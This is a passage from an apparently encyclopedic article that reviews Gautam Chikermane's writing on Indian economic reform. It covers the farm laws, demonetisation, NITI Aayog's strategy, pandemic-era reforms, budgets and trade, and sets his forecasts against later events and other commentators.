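Farming is the most difficult case for that faith. In September 2020 Modi's government passed three laws to free the trade in farm produce. They let farmers sell outside state-regulated markets, set rules for contracts between farmers and buyers, and loosened the limits on stockpiling in the Essential Commodities Act of 1955, another subject of *70 Policies*. Farmers and traders, mostly from Punjab and Haryana, feared that the laws would lead to the end of the minimum support price, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding India’s Contentious New Farm Laws* (2021). The Supreme Court suspended the laws, but protests continued, and in November 2021 Modi gave way and parliament repealed them.

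Chikermane opens *Reform Nation* by comparing the protests against the farm laws with those against the 1991 reforms. By Keetabikeeda's account, he sees the farm protests as the reverse of the earlier ones, because the economic arguments against the farm laws were weak but the politics behind them was strong. He thinks wealthy farmers joined the opposition parties and friendly media in spreading false stories, such as the claim that the government would abolish the support price. He concludes that reformers of any party will have to learn to manage protests by those who gain from the existing system, because the country cannot be "held hostage indefinitely to the personal gain of a few".

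He has a point about who protested, because farmers in Punjab and Haryana sell an unusually large share of their grain to the state and so had the most to lose from any change. He is also right that the laws did not abolish the support price. But the farmers were worried about a less direct effect. The state does much of its buying through the regulated markets, and if private traders drew business away to places where they paid no market fees, those markets might decline and state purchases with them. Events never tested this fear, so it has not been shown to be false.

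"A few" is also a strange description of the protesters, since *Protests against the Farm Laws*, an academic chapter, calls the movement the largest mobilisation of farmers since independence. The chapter also criticises the existing system, arguing that the Green Revolution, the intensive farming that made Punjab India's granary, rests on a fundamentally flawed model. Someone can believe that farming needed to change and still find the farmers' complaint about how the government went about it reasonable.

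The episode is a problem for the book's main comparison. Rao made lasting reforms with a minority government in an emergency, while Modi had to withdraw his despite a large majority and, by Chikermane's account, conviction. Kumaraswamy concluded that governments should build consensus and reform in stages, because sweeping change does more to unite its opponents than to help the government carry it out. He has some support from Rai and Burman (2022), who found in *India's Reformist Trajectory in Agricultural Marketing* that many states were reforming their own farm-marketing laws despite the repeal. Chikermane's book contains a good reply, quoted from the economist H.K. Paranjape, who warned that liberalisation "in doses" lets officials and politicians keep their discretionary powers, and that they have defeated every attempt at more basic change.

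### The third-largest economy

Chikermane expected India to become the world's third-largest economy "within this decade", or by about 2030. When the book came out in September 2022, India had just overtaken the United Kingdom to become the fifth-largest, but it has since lost that place. The IMF's October 2026 figures, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六*, put Japan fourth this year with $4.34 trillion, the United Kingdom fifth with $4.27 trillion and India sixth with $4.06 trillion.

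The IMF expects India to be the fourth-largest economy in 2027, with $4.52 trillion against $4.49 trillion for the United Kingdom and $4.47 trillion for Japan. A slight move in exchange rates could reverse that order, and an earlier forecast that India would pass Japan in 2025 proved wrong. To come third, India would also have to overtake Germany, which passed Japan to take third place in 2023. His forecast could still come true, but India has risen less in the ranking than he expected. The ranking is a poor measure of India's growth, which the IMF puts at 7 per cent for 2026, according to Business Today's *India to overtake Japan as world’s fourth largest economy in 2027* (2026). It is also a poor test of whether the reforms worked, because a ranking in dollars depends partly on the rupee's exchange rate.

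### His other books

Chikermane had already looked ahead to the end of the decade in *India 2030* (2021), a collection of essays he edited for Penguin. Its subtitle, *The Rise of a Rajasic Nation*, comes from rajas, which in Hindu philosophy is the quality of energy, ambition and restless activity, between the inertia of tamas and the balance of sattva. The word suggests a country that has overcome inertia but not yet found balance, which is a more qualified optimism than a ranking would convey.

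His remaining books are not mainly about economic policy. *The Disrupter* (2014) follows Arvind Kejriwal, the anti-corruption campaigner whose new Aam Aadmi ("common man") Party had taken power in Delhi the previous winter. The novel *Tunnel of Varanavat* (2016) starts from the Mahabharata episode in which the Pandava brothers escape through a tunnel from a house their enemies built to burn them in. *Reading Sri Aurobindo* (2022), which he co-edited, introduces the works of the nationalist leader who became a philosopher and yogi in Pondicherry, where Chikermane lives part of the time.

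## What has he argued in newspapers and magazines?

Chikermane wrote columns for the Hindustan Times and Inc before he joined the Observer Research Foundation (ORF). Since then he has written for outlets including the news sites The Quint and Firstpost, the business daily Mint and the website of ISPI, an Italian institute for international affairs. His ORF profile page lists twelve commentaries, nine of them published between July 2018 and January 2019 and the latest in October 2025. The list leaves out some of his work, such as a forecast for the world economy in 2024 that ORF Middle East published in December 2023.

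He also wrote ten essays for the magazine Open between October 2017 and February 2025. Titles such as *The War of Dharma* and *The Dance of Shiva* reflect his interest in religion and myth more than his economics. Seven of the ten appeared before his book *Reform Nation* came out, so he was already a contributor when the magazine reviewed it favourably.

Two of his headlines on the ORF list were forecasts. In September 2018 he wrote that India would remain "a growth story in the foreseeable future". Growth fell quarter after quarter following Modi's re-election in 2019, according to Chatham House's *Will COVID-19 Trigger Economic Reform in India?* (2020). The economy then shrank during the pandemic before recovering. In January 2019, in a column on reservations, the quotas for disadvantaged groups in government jobs and colleges, he placed India "on the edge of a fiscal precipice". The government's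 deficit did widen sharply in 2020, but because of the pandemic.

### Demonetisation and its data

On the evening of 8 November 2016, Modi announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would cease to be legal tender at midnight. The main target was "black money", income hidden from the tax authorities. People with hoards of undeclared cash would have to take it to a bank and explain it, or lose it, so supporters expected that many of the notes would never be returned. In August 2018 the Reserve Bank of India reported that 99.3 per cent of the notes had been returned. Many commentators concluded that demonetisation had failed.

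Chikermane disputed this at once in The Quint's *Demonetisation is Dead, Long Live Demonetisation* (2018). He pointed out that the figure was hardly news, since the Reserve Bank had reported 98.96 per cent a year earlier, and he compared the critics to people reading tea leaves. This was a poor answer, because the critics' case rested on almost all the notes having returned, which was already true at 98.96 per cent. Chikermane also conceded most of their case, writing that there was no evidence that the policy had destroyed unaccounted-for money, reduced bribery or cut the number of counterfeit notes.

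His main defence of demonetisation was that it had created a record of who held the cash. Banks must verify their customers' identities, so each large deposit now had a name attached. Officials could compare the deposit with the person's declared income and investigate any discrepancies. He cited early results from the tax department. After it searched 900 groups, they admitted to 164 billion rupees of undisclosed income, and its inspections in 8,239 other cases detected 67 billion more. The department had also selected more than 60,000 people for investigation. Two agencies had arrested 56 people between them, which he called insignificant "but definitely a beginning".

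The undisclosed income in those two figures equals about 1.5 per cent of the roughly 15.4 trillion rupees in notes that the government withdrew. Cash deposits can also directly reveal only part of people's undeclared wealth. Brookings' *Demonetisation thereafter proposing a new abnormal* cites studies which found that Indians keep only 5 to 6 per cent of such wealth in cash, and the rest in businesses, shares, property and bank accounts under other people's names. Chikermane could reply that a suspicious deposit may lead investigators to the rest. The department was indeed examining more than 6,000 expensive property purchases, but a government can investigate those without first cancelling most of its currency.

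Chikermane acknowledged that demonetisation had lowered demand, broken supply chains and particularly harmed small businesses that dealt in cash, but he thought the slowdown had been temporary. Chatham House disagreed, writing in May 2020 that the hardship was still affecting the economy when the pandemic arrived. Koning (2018), in *the demonetization gap*, suggested cancelling only notes with certain serial numbers, or marking the old notes with stickers and withdrawing them slowly, which would have prevented the worst cash shortages. Even with these changes, he thought demonetisation was too blunt a tool against tax evasion.

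Chikermane's trust in the tax department is surprising, because he usually worries about what officials do with their power. The column doesn't address the risk of bribery, even though an investigator who can open a case against any of 60,000 depositors has much the same opportunity to demand a bribe as the factory inspectors he criticised in *Jailed for Doing Business*.

### Land, labour and robots

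In December 2018, four months before a general election, the government's policy body, NITI Aayog, published *Strategy for New India @ 75* (2018), which set goals for 2022–23 in 41 areas. Five days later, in *NITI Aayog's strategy paper is a collection of worn-out homilies*, Chikermane (2018) praised its three chapters on farming and dismissed most of the rest. The column appeared on Firstpost, part of the Network18 group that Reliance had bought in 2014. The site's author note still listed him as Reliance's new media director, although he had already moved to ORF.

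He objected that NITI Aayog had set targets without the policies to reach them. It wanted the economy to grow from $2.7 trillion to $4 trillion in five years, exports to rise from $478 billion to $800 billion, and manufacturing to rise from 15 to 25 per cent of the economy. He calculated that the first target required growth of 8.2 per cent a year, almost a percentage point more than forecasters expected, and thought it "almost within reach" if India made big changes. *Strategy?* (2018), a column from NIPFP, a public-finance institute in New Delhi, made a similar complaint. Its author expected a plan of action to set out what the government would do and how, but found no growth strategy in the chapter on growth.

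India's economy was still well short of $4 trillion in 2022–23, and manufacturing never came close to a quarter of it. Exports, however, reached about $776 billion that year, slightly below the target, without the land and labour reforms Chikermane considered essential. The pandemic makes all three figures a poor test of his argument.

NITI Aayog proposed simpler labour laws, stricter compliance and a minimum wage for every job. Chikermane thought simplifying the laws was an old idea that had never overcome political resistance. He expected stricter compliance to do harm, because enforcing bad laws more strictly would burden manufacturers and help corrupt officials.

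He then turned to artificial intelligence and robotics, asking why a manufacturer shouldn't use robots if labour rules stayed the same or became heavier. He wanted laws that would encourage entrepreneurs "to use labour rather than machines". His logic is sound but incomplete. Each extra duty towards a worker makes a machine relatively cheaper, but he gave no figures for the cost of either, and a robot that becomes cheap enough will replace workers under any labour law. AI comes up only in passing in his columns, and none of the commentaries on ORF's list is about regulating it.

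His criticism on land was more original. NITI Aayog mainly proposed better information about prices and compensation, and a web portal to make land acquisition for roads more transparent. Chikermane thought the underlying problem was landowners' distrust of the state, which he considered justified. He cited estimates that between 1947 and 2004 the acquisition of 25 million hectares had displaced 60 million people, many of whom struggled to get their compensation. A 2013 law tried to protect owners but, in his view, went too far the other way and produced a stalemate. He suggested "land value capture", which Japan and South Korea had used. A planned railway or road raises the value of nearby land, and the government uses part of that expected gain to pay for the project. This would help with the cost, but an owner who distrusts the state's promises of compensation may not trust it to share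 future gains either.

The four labour codes that took effect in November 2025, almost seven years after the column, simplified the law as he wanted. They also extended the minimum wage to all workers, one of the proposals he had criticised for missing "the big picture". He had cited the troubles of Air India, then the state airline, to cast doubt on NITI Aayog's talk of selling public companies. He was too pessimistic about the airline, which the government sold to the Tata Group in January 2022.

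### Was the pandemic another 1991?

Eighteen months later, in *COVID-19 could be Modi's reform moment* (2020), Chikermane argued that the pandemic could open the way for bigger reforms by forcing the state to act, as the shortage of foreign exchange had in 1991. He saw early signs of this in the national government, the states and the courts. The Observer Research Foundation published the article after it first appeared on ISPI's website.

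The column is hard to reconcile with the subtitle of *Reform Nation*, which came out two years later and credits Modi with "convictions". In the column, Chikermane called Modi "a reluctant reformer" who relied on small steps despite a majority in parliament. He wrote that no reform since 1991 had matched what Rao and Manmohan Singh did together. If Modi needed a pandemic to act boldly, he was more like the constrained Rao of the book's subtitle than a leader driven by belief.

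The most important sign was the cabinet's approval, on 3 June 2020, of the three farm measures that parliament passed that September. Chikermane argued that the old limits on stockpiling stopped traders from buying at harvest and selling in the lean season, so nobody had a reason to build warehouses. He also argued that the state-regulated markets let licensed agents act together as a single buyer and hold down the price paid to farmers. He wrote that investment in farming should start once these obstacles were gone. In the column, he acknowledged that states not governed by Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) might resist, but he did not warn of the farmers' protests that defeated the laws.

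Other writers were more doubtful at the time. Chatham House saw contradictory signals about which direction any reform would take. Deccan Herald's *Coronavirus turning a crisis into a policy opportunity* called the belief that crises produce reform a fairy tale. It drew on the American political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that an issue reaches the top of a government's agenda when a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon's account explains the difference between 1991 and 2020 better than the size of the crisis does. Economists had solutions ready in both years, but in 2020 the government had not won over the farmers those solutions would affect.

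Chikermane's examples from the states show what kind of deregulation he favours. He praised Madhya Pradesh for promising to register businesses within a day, extend factory licences from one year to ten and cut the number of registers a firm must keep from 61 to one. He criticised Uttar Pradesh for trying to suspend minimum wages and safety laws for three years, in an order the state withdrew after a court challenge. His objections were practical, and he did not argue that workers needed the protections. He thought the order would not survive review by the national government or the courts, and that a new investor would hardly benefit from it because a factory takes 24 to 30 months to build.

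He was also pleased that the Supreme Court had introduced electronic filing and virtual hearings, which he described as "embracing artificial intelligence and other technologies". Most of what he listed was ordinary digitisation, such as paying fees and submitting documents online. He proposed judging the new system by whether the backlog of cases fell. The backlog rose, passing 50 million cases across all of India's courts in 2023. Lockdowns contributed to the increase, so it doesn't prove that the technology was useless.

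His hopes for private enterprise in space and nuclear energy have come closer to being met. In the column, he welcomed the government's decisions to let private firms launch satellites and to allow research reactors run in partnership with the state. Skyroot, a private company, launched a rocket on a suborbital flight in November 2022. The Government of India has since opened nuclear power generation to private companies, as it promised in its February 2025 budget.

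### Budgets and trade wars

That budget also freed people earning up to 1.2 million rupees a year from income tax. Three days earlier, Chikermane had called for "economic statecraft", the use of economic policy to strengthen a country's position abroad. On budget day, in the Observer Research Foundation's *Budget 2025* (2025), he praised the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, for giving taxpayers relief without losing control of the deficit. He compared her to Alfred Hitchcock because she mentioned the middle class in paragraph 6 of her speech but kept it waiting for the tax cut until paragraph 161.

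In *Budget 2025*, Praveen Chakravarty (2025), who heads the Congress party's organisation for professionals, saw only tinkering. He noted that the government's own economic survey had just urged it to "get out of the way". He counted two places in the speech where Sitharaman promised to remove something and 20 where she promised to set something up. He spoke for a rival party and a count of phrases is a crude measure, but Chikermane had made much the same complaint about NITI Aayog in 2018.

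The next budget was closer to the statecraft he had asked for, mainly because of American tariffs. Bloomberg's *Modi Takes Aim at Trump Threats With Budget to Shield India* (2026) reported help for exporters, new support for semiconductors and for rare earths and other critical minerals, and an 18 per cent rise in defence spending.

In *Oceans Are Getting Roiled While the Fabric of World Trade Gets Tattered* (Mint, 2025), Chikermane blamed "two bullies" for damaging world trade. He argued that China had used its Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure projects to trap countries in debt, while Donald Trump had imposed tariffs on allies and rivals alike. He expected the contest to move to the oceans, which carry about 80 per cent of trade in goods, and to undersea cables, which carry $10 trillion in financial flows a day. He named the Suez and Panama canals, the South China Sea and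 the straits of Hormuz and Malacca as places where conflict could interrupt trade.

These dangers are real, but his figures show how much passes through the oceans, not that trade is collapsing. He reported that world trade had risen to more than $32 trillion in 2024. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, cited World Trade Organization projections that growth in the volume of goods traded would slow from 2.4 per cent in 2025 to 0.5 per cent in 2026, which is close to stagnation but not a collapse.

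He also wrote that China had tried to "capture the world's data through its 5G infrastructure" until other countries saw the threat. This goes further than his 2019 paper on Huawei, in which he mainly argued that Chinese law created a risk of spying. In the column, he presents the attempt as a fact and offers no evidence.

Chikermane thought Trump's tariffs might push India and China into "an uncomfortable alliance of convenience", and that the two could even work together in the Indian Ocean if the United States left it. Less than four months later, Trump announced a cut in the tariff on Indian exports from 50 to 18 per cent (Open, 2026), which removed much of the pressure towards such an alliance. That same week, Bloomberg described India's higher defence spending as protection against China and Pakistan.
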